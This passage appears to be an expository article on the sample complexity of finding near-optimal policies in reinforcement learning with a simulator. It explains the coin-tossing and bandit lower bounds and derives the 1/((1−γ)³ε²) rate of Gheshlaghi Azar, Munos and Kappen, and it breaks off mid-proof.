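# Sample complexity of finding near-optimal policies in reinforcement learning: the one-over-epsilon-squared benchmark and its lower bounds

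## Background: decision processes, near-optimal policies and samples

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time when each action brings a reward and also changes the situation in which the next choice arises. The learner does not know in advance how its environment responds to actions and has to find out from data. Sample complexity is the number of observed responses the learner needs to find a way of acting whose long-run reward is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best possible. In the most thoroughly studied case, with finitely many situations and a simulator to query, this number is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) up to logarithmic factors. Such results are easy to misread because ε can refer to errors in different quantities. The symbols S, A and γ come from the Markov decision process, the model in which theorists pose the problem.

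### A machine with two states

A discounted Markov decision process (MDP) has S states and A actions available in each state. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives less weight to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up and assumes that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

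In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it slowly, which earns 0.8 and never breaks it, or fast, which earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.5. Once it is broken, the operator can repair it, which takes one step, or wait, which leaves it broken. Neither repairing nor waiting earns anything.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* at γ = 0.9 |
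|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | slow | 0.8 | working | 8.00 |
| working | fast | 1 | working or broken, probability ½ each | 7.84 |
| broken | repair | 0 | working | 7.20 |
| broken | wait | 0 | broken | 6.48 |

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onward, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, running the machine slowly forever has value 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. If the machine starts broken, repairing it and then running it slowly forever has value 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the same rewards arrive one step later.

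The policy "run fast, repair when broken" has value v from the working state and 0.9v from the broken state, so v = 1 + 0.9 × (½v + ½ × 0.9v), which gives v ≈ 6.90. The extra 0.2 per step does not make up for the reward lost during repairs.

That equation for v is a Bellman equation: the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of wherever the process goes next. The same idea works for single actions. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards, and the optimal action-value function Q* is the best achievable value after that one action. It satisfies

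Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. For the fast row of the table this reads 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 8 + ½ × 7.2) = 7.84. The largest Q* in a state is the optimal value V*(s), and any action that attains it is an optimal action there. So the best policy for this machine is to run slowly and repair.

Samples are needed only because the transition probabilities P are unknown. If P were known, value iteration could compute Q* to any desired accuracy without them. It starts from any guess at Q* and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

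### The effective horizon and the size of ε

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Another measure of the horizon is the number of steps it takes a reward to lose half its weight, roughly 7 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Both extremes can occur in one problem. For example, the RL Theory lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* use an MDP in which a single action determines whether the process enters a "heaven" state, where the reward is 1 forever, or a "hell" state, where it is 0 forever.

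Because the range of possible values grows with γ, keeping ε fixed as γ rises requires a much better policy. An error of 1 is a tenth of the range at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth of it at γ = 0.99. For the machine, running fast instead of slowly loses 8 − 6.90 = 1.10 at γ = 0.9. If only γ changes, to 0.99, the loss is about 80 − 66.9 = 13.1. The two losses are similar as shares of the range (11 and 13 per cent), but the second is twelve times the first in absolute terms. An ε can also be too large to be useful. RL Theory points out that if the best achievable value in some MDP is only 0.01, a guarantee with ε = 0.5 is uninformative.

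A policy is ε-optimal if V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε in every state s. At γ = 0.9, the fast policy's value is 1.10 below optimal in the working state and 0.99 below optimal in the broken state. It is therefore not 1-optimal, even though it meets the bound when the machine starts broken.

### Data from a simulator

Most of the sharp results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a fresh random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Each returned state is one sample. The idea goes back to Kearns and Singh's 1998 paper *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, which defined a "parallel sampling" routine that returns one next state for every state-action pair at once, so each call counts as SA samples.

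Their reason was that earlier convergence results did not separate how well the learner gets around the environment from how well it uses what it observes. An operator who always runs the machine slowly never sees it broken and so never learns what a repair does. In larger problems, some states are hard for any policy to reach, and reaching them can take far more steps than the rest of learning. A simulator removes those steps by letting the learner sample any state directly. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, describes it as the most favourable way of collecting data, which also makes it a natural baseline, because anything impossible with a simulator is also impossible for a learner that has to reach each state through its own actions.

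In other settings, the learner has less control over its data. In online learning, it sees only the consequences of its own actions, in the order they happen. In offline learning, it receives a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot collect more data.

A simulator can be sampled in two ways. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, call sampling oblivious, or nonadaptive, when the number of samples from each state-action pair does not depend on any outcome, for instance ten from each. Sampling is adaptive when each query may depend on all earlier outcomes. An adaptive operator might notice that "slow" has led to "working" every time and use the remaining queries on "fast", where the outcomes vary.

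An adaptive learner can run any oblivious method, so any number of samples that suffices for an oblivious learner also suffices for an adaptive one. But a proof that no oblivious method can succeed with n samples does not rule out an adaptive method that can.

### What a guarantee promises

Suppose the operator uses the plug-in method, drawing ten samples from each of the four state-action pairs, estimating the transition probabilities by counting, and solving the estimated MDP as if it were the true one. Three of the pairs have only one possible outcome, so their estimates are exact. The fast pair has two equally likely outcomes, and the resulting policy runs fast if the estimated breakdown probability is below about 0.28. This happens when the ten fast runs include at most two breakdowns, which has probability 56/1024, or about 5.5 per cent. The operator therefore finds the optimal policy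 from forty samples about 94.5 per cent of the time.

Some chance of failure is unavoidable with random data, so guarantees include a second parameter, δ, the failure probability that the user will tolerate. An (ε, δ) guarantee means that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. This must hold for every MDP in a stated class, a requirement that Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) include in their definition of an (ε, δ)-correct algorithm in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Without that requirement, the question would be trivial. An algorithm that ignores all data and always answers "run slowly, repair when broken" is perfect on this machine and needs no samples.

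An upper bound of n on sample complexity means that n samples are enough for a particular algorithm on every MDP in the class. A lower bound of n means that every algorithm given fewer than n samples fails with probability above δ on at least one MDP in the class, though that MDP may differ between algorithms.

An algorithm's worst case is the largest number of samples it needs on any problem in the class. The minimax sample complexity is the smallest worst case over all algorithms. If an upper and a lower bound on this number match, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, although a particular problem may need far fewer samples.

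Theorists state these bounds without constant factors. The notation n = O(f) means that n is at most a constant times f, where the constant does not depend on S, A, γ, ε or δ. Similarly, n = Ω(f) means that n is at least such a constant times f, and n = Θ(f) means both. A tilde over any of these symbols means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

The omitted factors can be large. Zurek and Chen prove an upper bound for the plug-in method with an explicit constant, 37² × log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair. For an MDP the size of the machine, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9.8 million samples per pair. Without the constant and logarithm, the expression gives 1,000, and in the example ten were nearly enough. Much of the gap between 9.8 million and 1,000 is probably due to slack in the proof. The gap between 1,000 and ten arises because this machine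 is an easy member of the class. Bounds like these show how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks or the horizon lengthens, but they are a poor guide to how much data to collect.

### Estimating values and finding policies

An error of ε can refer to estimating Q*, finding a good policy, or evaluating a given policy. The operator can use the same forty samples for all three tasks, but with very different errors. The table gives these errors at γ = 0.9 for a few possible outcomes of the ten fast runs. The evaluation column is for the policy "run fast, repair when broken", whose true value from the working state is 6.90.

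| Breakdowns in 10 fast runs | Loss of the chosen policy | Largest error in estimated Q* | Error in evaluating the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.37 |

With nine breakdowns, the operator greatly underestimates the value of running fast but still finds the best policy, because running fast is a bad option. Finding the best policy only requires that the best action have the highest estimated value.

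A more extreme case, with no randomness, is value iteration on the true machine, started from zero and stopped after two passes. The estimates for slow, fast, repair and wait are 1.7, 1.45, 0.9 and 0, against true values of 8, 7.84, 7.2 and 6.48. The largest error is 6.48 on a scale that ends at 10, yet the policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state is exactly optimal.

None of these tasks requires learning the transition probabilities accurately. The number of samples needed grows like SA, more slowly than Jamieson's naive starting guess of S²A, the number of entries in the full table of probabilities. Kearns and Singh had already noticed how odd this looks. For fixed ε and δ, the number of samples per state-action pair needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of states to give a near-optimal policy, so the estimated model is almost entirely zeros and bears little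 resemblance to the truth. Evaluating a single policy needs fewer samples by a further factor of A, because the learner only has to sample the actions which that policy takes. Chen and colleagues give a bound of order S/((1−γ)³ε²), again up to logarithms.

Although a good policy can come from bad estimates, small estimation errors can also lead to a large loss. A policy is greedy with respect to an estimate of Q* if it takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. Suppose the operator's estimates are 7.91 for slow and 7.93 for fast. Both are within 0.09 of the truth, but the greedy policy runs fast and loses 1.10, about twelve times the estimation error. At γ = 0.99 the true values are 80 and about 79.8, so errors of 0.1 can reverse their order, and the greedy policy then loses 13.1.

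Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that if every estimate of Q* is within ε of the truth, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). Their result sharpened and extended an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas. To prove the bound, let L be the greedy policy's largest loss from any state. The greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the optimal action's, and each estimate is off by at most ε, so taking the greedy action once loses at most 2ε. From the next step on, the policy loses at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2ε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the policy can repeat the same small mistake at every step of the effective horizon. When the estimate is of V* instead and the operator looks one step ahead with the true probabilities, the bound is 2γε/(1−γ).

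To guarantee an ε-optimal policy from this result, one must estimate Q* to within ε(1−γ)/2. Because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, this multiplies the samples needed to estimate Q* to within ε by a factor of order 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report the same gap in the bounds known before their work, which were of order 1/(1−γ)⁴ for estimating Q* and 1/(1−γ)⁶ for finding a policy. Jamieson calls this "horizon amplification" and notes that a sharper analysis of the plug-in method avoids it, so the extra factor comes from the two-step argument and is not inherent in finding a policy.

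A lower bound of n samples for estimating Q* within ε does not by itself show that finding an ε-optimal policy takes n samples, because a policy can be ε-optimal even when the estimate of Q* is off by more than ε, as in the machine example.

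## Why accuracy epsilon costs about one over epsilon squared samples

The square of ε in these bounds comes from estimating a probability, not from sequential choice. It also appears when someone tosses a coin to find out whether it is fair, and the operator of the machine does much the same when estimating how often a fast run causes a breakdown.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, and a statistician must decide which, with error probability at most δ in either case. After n tosses, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about one standard deviation, or 1/(2√n). The statistician can distinguish the two cases once this noise is smaller than the gap ε, which requires n to be of order 1/ε², so halving the gap quadruples the number of tosses.

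Hoeffding's inequality turns this estimate into a guarantee. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the average exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound holds for falling short by t or more. A natural test is to call the coin biased if the share of heads is above 1/2 + ε/2. The test is wrong only if the share differs from its expected value by at least ε/2, which has probability at most exp(−nε²/2). This probability is at most δ once n reaches 2 ln(1/δ)/ε².

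Proving that no other test could do much better requires a measure of how much information a toss provides. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, or the average evidence in favour of P when P is true. Suppose ε = 0.1 and we toss a fair coin to distinguish it from one that lands heads with probability 0.6. Each tail is evidence of 0.223 for fairness, and each head is evidence of 0.182 against it, so the average is only 0.020 per toss. In general the divergence is −½ ln(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε² for small ε. The evidence from a single toss is roughly proportional to ε, but the average is proportional to ε² because the evidence from heads and tails nearly cancels.

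Divergences add up over independent tosses, so the total for n tosses is about 2nε², and processing the data cannot increase it. If a test is right with probability at least 1−δ for both coins, the divergence between its two verdict distributions is at least (1−2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ), which is 2.65 at δ = 0.05. The total divergence of the tosses must be at least this large. With a divergence of 0.0204 per toss, n must be at least 2.65/0.0204, or about 130.

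| Tosses needed at δ = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the divergence | 130 | 13,200 |
| Best test with a fixed number of tosses (approximate) | 270 | 27,000 |
| Upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality | 600 | 60,000 |

The two bounds differ by a factor of less than five, and both grow a hundredfold when ε shrinks tenfold. Both also grow in proportion to log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, so telling the coins apart takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² flips.

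The 1/ε² rate requires both outcomes to be reasonably common under both coins. Suppose one coin never lands heads and another does so 1 per cent of the time. A single head identifies the second coin, and about 300 tosses without one are enough to rule it out at δ = 0.05. Telling a 50 per cent coin from a 51 per cent coin takes ninety times as many tosses. Detecting a rare but conclusive event takes only about 1/ε samples, so a lower bound built on such events cannot produce 1/ε².

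### Finding the best of many coins

In the multi-armed bandit problem, the learner has K coins, or "arms", with unknown probabilities of heads, and must pick one whose probability is within ε of the highest. This is a decision process with one state, K actions and a horizon of one step.

The obvious method is to toss every coin equally often and pick the one with the most heads. It succeeds if all K averages are within ε/2 of the coins' true probabilities of heads. To keep the total probability of failure below δ, the learner can limit each coin's probability of failure to δ/K. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ) tosses per coin are enough, so the total is of order K log(K/δ)/ε².

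With equal sampling, the extra log K is unavoidable. Suppose there are 999 fair coins and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and each is tossed 270 times. That was enough to test a single coin, but the fair coin with the most heads will also show about 60 per cent heads, so the learner will pick a wrong coin roughly half the time. Estimating all K probabilities to within ε also requires the extra log K, even with adaptive sampling, because each estimate is another chance of error.

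An adaptive learner who only wants a good coin can avoid it. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method called median elimination. In each round, the learner tosses all the remaining coins equally often and discards the half with the lower averages. A round succeeds if the best remaining coin, or another nearly as good, finishes in the upper half. It fails only if the best coin does unusually badly, or if at least half of the remaining coins are clearly worse than the best and yet overtake it. The probability of the second event does not grow with K, so the learner does not need to guard against every coin separately.

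The losses from all rounds must add up to at most ε, so later rounds have to be more accurate. The loss allowed per round starts at ε/4 and shrinks by a quarter each time, which raises the tosses per coin by a factor of 16/9. Since the number of coins halves, each round takes about 8/9 as many tosses as the one before, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The total stays within a constant multiple of the first round's tosses, so it is of order K log(1/δ)/ε².

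The improvement matters much more for theory than for practice. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first round alone takes about 30,600 tosses per coin. Equal sampling takes about 2,100 per coin when K is 1,000, and it would still need fewer tosses with 10⁶⁰ coins.

### How a minimax lower bound works

*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proved that no method for K coins, adaptive or not, can improve on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² tosses. It credits the two-coin version to Herman Chernoff and to Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett, whose proof covered only a number of tosses fixed in advance. An earlier bound for K coins, by Even-Dar et al. (2002), applied only when δ was larger than 1/K.

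The proof uses K + 1 coins. Coin 0 has probability 1/2 + ε/2 of heads in every problem. In the base problem all the other coins are fair, so coin 0 is the best. In each of K variants, one of the other coins has probability 1/2 + ε and is the best instead. Choosing any coin but the best loses at least ε/2, so a learner guaranteed to lose less than that must pick coin 0 in the base problem and the improved coin in each variant.

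Suppose that in the base problem the learner tosses coin 7 only a few times on average. The variant in which coin 7 is improved differs from the base problem only in the results of those tosses. If their expected number is well below log(1/δ)/ε², the total divergence is too small to tell the two problems apart, and the learner will pick coin 0 in the variant with probability above δ. To avoid this, the learner has to toss coin 7 about log(1/δ)/ε² times, and likewise each of the other K − 1 coins, although none of them is worth picking in the base problem.

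The constants in such proofs can be very loose. For a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.001, Mannor and Tsitsiklis's constants give a lower bound of only 1.4 tosses per coin, while the divergence calculation gives 79 for the same family of problems.

Most minimax lower bounds follow this plan. One builds a family of problems that produce similar data but have no single answer that is good for all of them. One then bounds the divergence each sample can contribute, and shows that with too few samples every method must fail on some problem in the family with probability above δ. Much of the skill is in choosing the gap between the problems. It must be wide enough that a wrong answer is suboptimal by more than ε, but otherwise as narrow as possible, because the divergence per sample falls with the square of the gap.

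The result depends on each of these ingredients. If the learner knows the list of probabilities and only has to find out which coin has which, the class of problems is smaller, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the expected number of tosses drops to order (K + log(1/δ))/ε². With 1,000 coins and δ = 10⁻⁶, log(1/δ) is about 14, so the expected number falls by a factor of nearly 14, ignoring constants. The largest possible number of tosses, however, is still of order K log(1/δ)/ε² in this setting.

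A lower bound can also fail to hold when the type of data access changes. For example, sampling all K arms equally requires a factor of log K, which median elimination avoids by sampling adaptively. But a lower bound for adaptive use of a simulator also holds for online learning, because online learning is at least as hard, as Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*.

A sample complexity lower bound depends on how error is measured. In decision processes with only one action per state, estimating the values to within ε can take on the order of 1/ε² samples, but finding an optimal policy takes none, because there is only one policy. A lower bound proved on these processes therefore applies only to estimating values.

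A minimax bound describes the hardest problems in a class, not typical ones. If one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent, a modest number of tosses per coin will find the best coin, however small ε is.

### From coins to decision processes

To extend the bandit bound to Markov decision processes, one can place a bandit problem in each state. Each of S states has A actions, and every action leads either to "heaven" (reward 1 forever) or to "hell" (reward 0 forever). All other rewards are zero. The learner does not know the probability p with which each action leads to heaven, so each call to the simulator is like one toss of a coin with unknown bias.

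An action's value is γp/(1−γ), which is 9p at γ = 0.9 and 99p at γ = 0.99. With ε = 1, a wrong action costs more than ε if its probability of reaching heaven is more than 0.111 below the best in the first case, and more than 0.0101 below it in the second. In general the learner has to detect gaps of about ε(1−γ). Tosses in one state reveal nothing about the coins in another, and an ε-optimal policy must do well in all S states, so the learner has to solve S separate bandit problems. Putting the smaller gap into the bandit bound gives

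SA log(1/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²),

up to a constant, for γ not close to zero.

Even-Dar and colleagues obtained the same expression with random rewards. In their construction the process never leaves its starting state, and each action's reward is a coin toss. An advantage of 2(1−γ)ε per step adds up to 2ε over the whole future. They state the theorem for γ below an unspecified constant, but the construction works for any γ below 1, since a larger γ only narrows the gap between the coins' biases.

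The factor 1/(1−γ)² in this bound reflects the scale of the values, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). If we measure the error as a fraction of that maximum, e = ε(1−γ), the bound becomes SA log(1/δ)/e², the same as for S sets of A coins. The construction doesn't make planning over a long future any harder than making a single choice with large stakes. To get a third factor of 1/(1−γ), the lower bound needs problems in which the process keeps returning to the same uncertain transition.

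### Upper and lower bounds before 2012

The early upper bounds applied Hoeffding's inequality to the values of sampled next states. Kearns and Singh showed that about log(S/δ)/ε² samples per state-action pair are enough for the plug-in method, ignoring a term that grows very slowly with 1/ε. Phased Q-learning, which updates its value estimates with a fresh batch of samples in each round, needs a factor of log(1/ε) more samples. They treated the effective horizon as a constant, so their bounds establish the 1/ε² dependence but don't show explicitly how the number of samples depends on γ.

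Jamieson gives a short derivation of that dependence for the plug-in method. Next-state values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so an average over n samples is off by about 1/((1−γ)√n). This error can occur at every step of the effective horizon, which multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ). The estimate of Q* is then off by about 1/((1−γ)²√n), and reducing this error to ε takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per state-action pair. Using Singh and Yee's bound to get from this estimate to a policy raises the exponent on 1/(1−γ) from 4 to 6. The argument assumes that every value estimate could be as noisy as its range allows and that the errors at all steps add up without canceling.

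Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems that end after T steps and measured values as average reward per step. He proved an upper bound of order SAT³/ε² and a lower bound of order SAT/ε, again up to logarithms. In his hard example, one of the A actions leads to a rewarding state with probability of order ε/T, and the others never do. A single such transition identifies the right action, just as a single head distinguishes a coin that rarely lands heads from one that never does, so the lower bound scales as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

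The table gives these results on the scale of total reward and omits logarithmic factors. H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), or T in Kakade's result.

| Source | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh | SA/ε², with H held constant | none |
| Kakade | SAH⁵/ε² | SAH²/ε |
| Even-Dar and colleagues | SAH⁷/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
| Best earlier rates cited by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | SAH⁴/ε² for Q*, SAH⁶/ε² for a policy | SAH²/ε² |

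Kakade's exponent of 5 is not directly comparable with the others because his policies may choose different actions in the same state at different steps. This avoids the extra loss in turning value estimates into a policy, so each estimate needs to be accurate only to about ε/H instead of ε/H², which removes two factors of H from the number of samples. The exponent of 7 comes from a version of phased Q-learning that runs median elimination in every state. Each run must be accurate to about ε/H² on values as large as H, which accounts for six factors of H. The seventh comes from drawing fresh samples in each of roughly H rounds.

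By this stage the dependence on S, A and ε was known up to logarithmic factors, but the dependence on the horizon H was not. The best upper and lower bounds for finding a policy differed by a factor of H⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, announced upper and lower bounds for estimating Q* that match at SAH³/ε². This is a factor of H below the previous upper bound for that problem and a factor of H above the previous lower bound.

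## The lower bound of Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues obtained the third factor of 1/(1−γ) in their lower bound by using problems in which the same uncertain transition recurs at every step, so that a small error in its probability adds up over the whole horizon. They restated the 2012 bound as Theorem 3 of their 2013 paper. Chen and colleagues call it the first tight minimax lower bound on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning.

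### The theorem

Theorem 3 is about estimating Q*, not finding a good policy. The algorithm outputs one number for each state-action pair, and its error is the largest gap between these numbers and Q* over all pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, δ)-correct if, on every MDP in a given class, this error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ.

Let N be the number of state-action pairs, which is SA if every state has A actions. According to the theorem, there are positive constants ε₀, δ₀, c₁ and c₂ and a class of MDPs with the following property. For every ε below ε₀ and every δ below δ₀, any algorithm that is (ε, δ)-correct on the class needs at least

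T = N log(N/(c₂δ)) / (c₁(1−γ)³ε²)

samples, rounded up to a whole number. The proof uses c₁ = 8,100 and c₂ = 72.

With 3,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 249,000 samples, or 83 per pair. At γ = 0.99 it is 249 million. The upper bound in the 2012 paper has the same form but much larger constants. At γ = 0.9 it is about 275 billion samples, roughly a million times the lower bound. The two bounds match only in how they grow with N, ε, δ and the horizon.

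The proof gives the range as ε up to 3 and γ from 0.4 upwards, which is too wide. At γ = 0.8 every value lies between 0 and 5, so an algorithm that always answers 2.5 is never off by more than 2.5 and meets ε = 3 without any data. This error in the constants doesn't affect the rate, because the theorem only states that some ε₀ exists. In their own version of the argument, Chen and colleagues require γ ≥ 2/3 and ε < 1/(32(1−γ)). The limit on ε is then 0.31 at γ = 0.9 and 3.1 at γ = 0.99.

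The published versions differ in which values of δ they allow. The journal article allows any δ below a constant δ₀. The 2012 paper and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' manuscript of the 2013 article only allow δ below δ₀/N, which makes the theorem weaker than it looks. If δ is smaller than 1/N, then log(N/δ) is less than 2 log(1/δ), so the N inside the logarithm adds at most a factor of two. The log N term is a separate claim only in the journal version, where δ can stay at 0.05 while N grows.

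### Machines that rarely break

To see how the hard problems work, suppose that the operator's machine earns 1 for every step it works, keeps working with probability q, and otherwise breaks and stays broken forever. A broken machine earns nothing. The value of a working machine then satisfies v = 1 + γqv, so

v = 1/(1−γq).

When γ and q are both close to 1, this value is very sensitive to q. At γ = 0.99, raising q from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the value by a third, from 50 to 67. A small change in the chance of surviving a single step has this large an effect because the machine has to survive again at every later step.

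The class in the theorem contains many such machines. In each of K states, the operator chooses among L actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different working machine. A working machine either keeps working or breaks, and the operator has only one action in either state. This gives KL choices, KL working states and KL broken states, so N = 3KL. Choosing a machine earns nothing and takes one step, so the action-value of that choice is γ/(1−γq).

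The proof compares two members of this class. In the first, M₀, every machine keeps working with probability p. In the second, M₁, every machine does so with probability p + α. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set

p = (4γ−1)/(3γ) and α = 2(1−γp)²ε/γ².

The chance of a breakdown in M₀ is then (1−γ)/(3γ), so a machine lasts about three times the effective horizon. The increase α is just large enough to put the values in M₀ and M₁ more than 2ε apart, so no single answer can be within ε of both. The table shows the numbers for ε = 0.1.

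| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of working on in M₀ | 0.963 | 0.99663 |
| Increase α in M₁ | 0.0044 | 0.000036 |
| Average steps before a breakdown in M₀ | 27 | 297 |
| Q* of choosing a machine in M₀ | 6.75 | 74.25 |
| Q* of choosing a machine in M₁ | 6.96 | 74.45 |

All the machines in M₀ are equally good, as are all those in M₁, so every policy is optimal in both and finding one takes no samples. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the introduction to the 2013 paper that no method can be significantly more efficient than theirs at estimating Q* "or the optimal policy". Theorem 3 does not imply this for policies. Chen and colleagues write that the bound extends to finding a policy, but their proof uses different problems, in which one action is slightly better than the rest.

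The identity N = SA also needs a caveat. Each MDP in the class has K + 2KL states, most with a single action, so the average number of actions per state is below 1.5 however large L is. With K = 100 and L = 10, there are 3,000 state-action pairs over 2,100 states. The theorem is stated in terms of N, and the class does not cover every combination of S and A.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also claim that the bound holds for every reinforcement learning algorithm, whether it uses a simulator or learns online. They add in a footnote that the algorithm need not sample every state-action pair equally often. Online learning is at least as hard as using a simulator, and on these problems it is harder, because the learner can never leave the state it enters after the first breakdown. Without restarts, it therefore learns about at most one machine.

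At almost the same time, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) studied online learning directly in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. They measured sample complexity as the number of time steps at which the learner's behaviour is not near-optimal. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups derived their upper and lower bounds independently, and Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound has the same order, N/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

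### Where the cube comes from

The third power of the horizon follows from a short calculation for one machine. To estimate its value v = 1/(1−γq) to within ε, the learner has to know q accurately enough, and the slope of v determines how accurately:

dv/dq = γ/(1−γq)².

Setting q = γ makes a machine last about one effective horizon. Then 1−γq = (1−γ)(1+γ), which is between one and two times 1−γ. The slope is therefore of order 1/(1−γ)², so a value difference of ε corresponds to a probability difference of order (1−γ)²ε.

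Each sample shows whether the machine survived one step, like a toss of a heavily biased coin. Its variance is q(1−q), which is about 1−γ when q = γ. As with the coins, the noise in the observed survival rate, √(q(1−q)/n), has to be as small as the difference in q, so n must be about the variance divided by the squared difference:

(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

With constants included, the exact result for q = γ is γ³/((1+γ)⁴(1−γ)³ε²), which approaches 1/(16(1−γ)³ε²) as γ approaches 1. The steps for ε = 0.1 are as follows.

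| At q = γ and ε = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a working machine | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| Slope of the value in q | 24.9 | 2,500 |
| Probability difference worth 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.000040 |
| Variance of one sample | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Samples needed, before logarithms | 5,600 | 6.2 million |

A horizon ten times as long costs about a thousand times as many samples for each machine.

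Counting breakdowns gives the same answer. At γ = 0.9, a machine with q = 0.9 breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a difference of 0.004 is 4 per cent of that. Measuring the rate of a rare event to within 4 per cent requires roughly 1/0.04², or about 600, occurrences. One sample in ten is a breakdown, so this takes about 6,000 samples. At γ = 0.99, the learner has to know the breakdown rate to within 0.4 per cent, which takes about 60,000 breakdowns at a rate of one per hundred samples. Two of the three factors of 1/(1−γ) come from the number of breakdowns the learner needs to see, and the third comes from the number of samples it takes to see each one.

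The calculation also shows why the exponent is 3 and not 4, as in the older upper bounds. The value is sensitive enough to q for a difference of (1−γ)²ε to matter only when q is close to 1, and then the outcome of a single step is almost certain, so its variance is small. Detecting the same difference in the bias of a nearly fair coin, whose variance is about 1/4, would require a number of samples that grows like 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The older analyses allowed for the largest sensitivity and the largest variance at once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues lowered the upper bound to the third power by taking the actual variance into account.

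Their choice of p makes the most of this trade-off. For a general q, the variance divided by the squared difference is

γ²q(1−q) / ((1−γq)⁴ε²).

At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 220 samples for q = 0.5, 5,600 for q = 0.9, 9,100 for q = 0.963 and 5,700 for q = 0.99. The hardest machines lie in the middle of this range because a machine that breaks often has a low value however precisely the learner knows q, and one that almost never breaks produces little noise. The paper's p is exactly the q that maximizes (1−q)/(1−γq)⁴. The sample count also includes a factor of q, but this makes hardly any difference near q = 1.

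### The proof for one pair

The calculation so far shows how many samples a sensible estimate needs. A lower bound must show that no other method can succeed with fewer. To prove this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio argument that Mannor and Tsitsiklis had used for coins.

Suppose that the learner observes t transitions from one working machine, and that it keeps working in k of them. This record is more or less probable in M₁ than in M₀ by the factor

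L₁/L₀ = (1 + α/p)^k × (1 − α/(1−p))^(t−k).

At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each step survived multiplies the ratio by 1.0046 and each breakdown multiplies it by 0.88. In M₀, a record of 27 steps has on average 26 survivals and one breakdown, which together multiply the ratio by 0.992. The evidence from the two outcomes almost cancels, as it did with the nearly fair coins, so a typical record from M₀ is only slightly less probable in M₁.

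The proof turns this into a contradiction. Let

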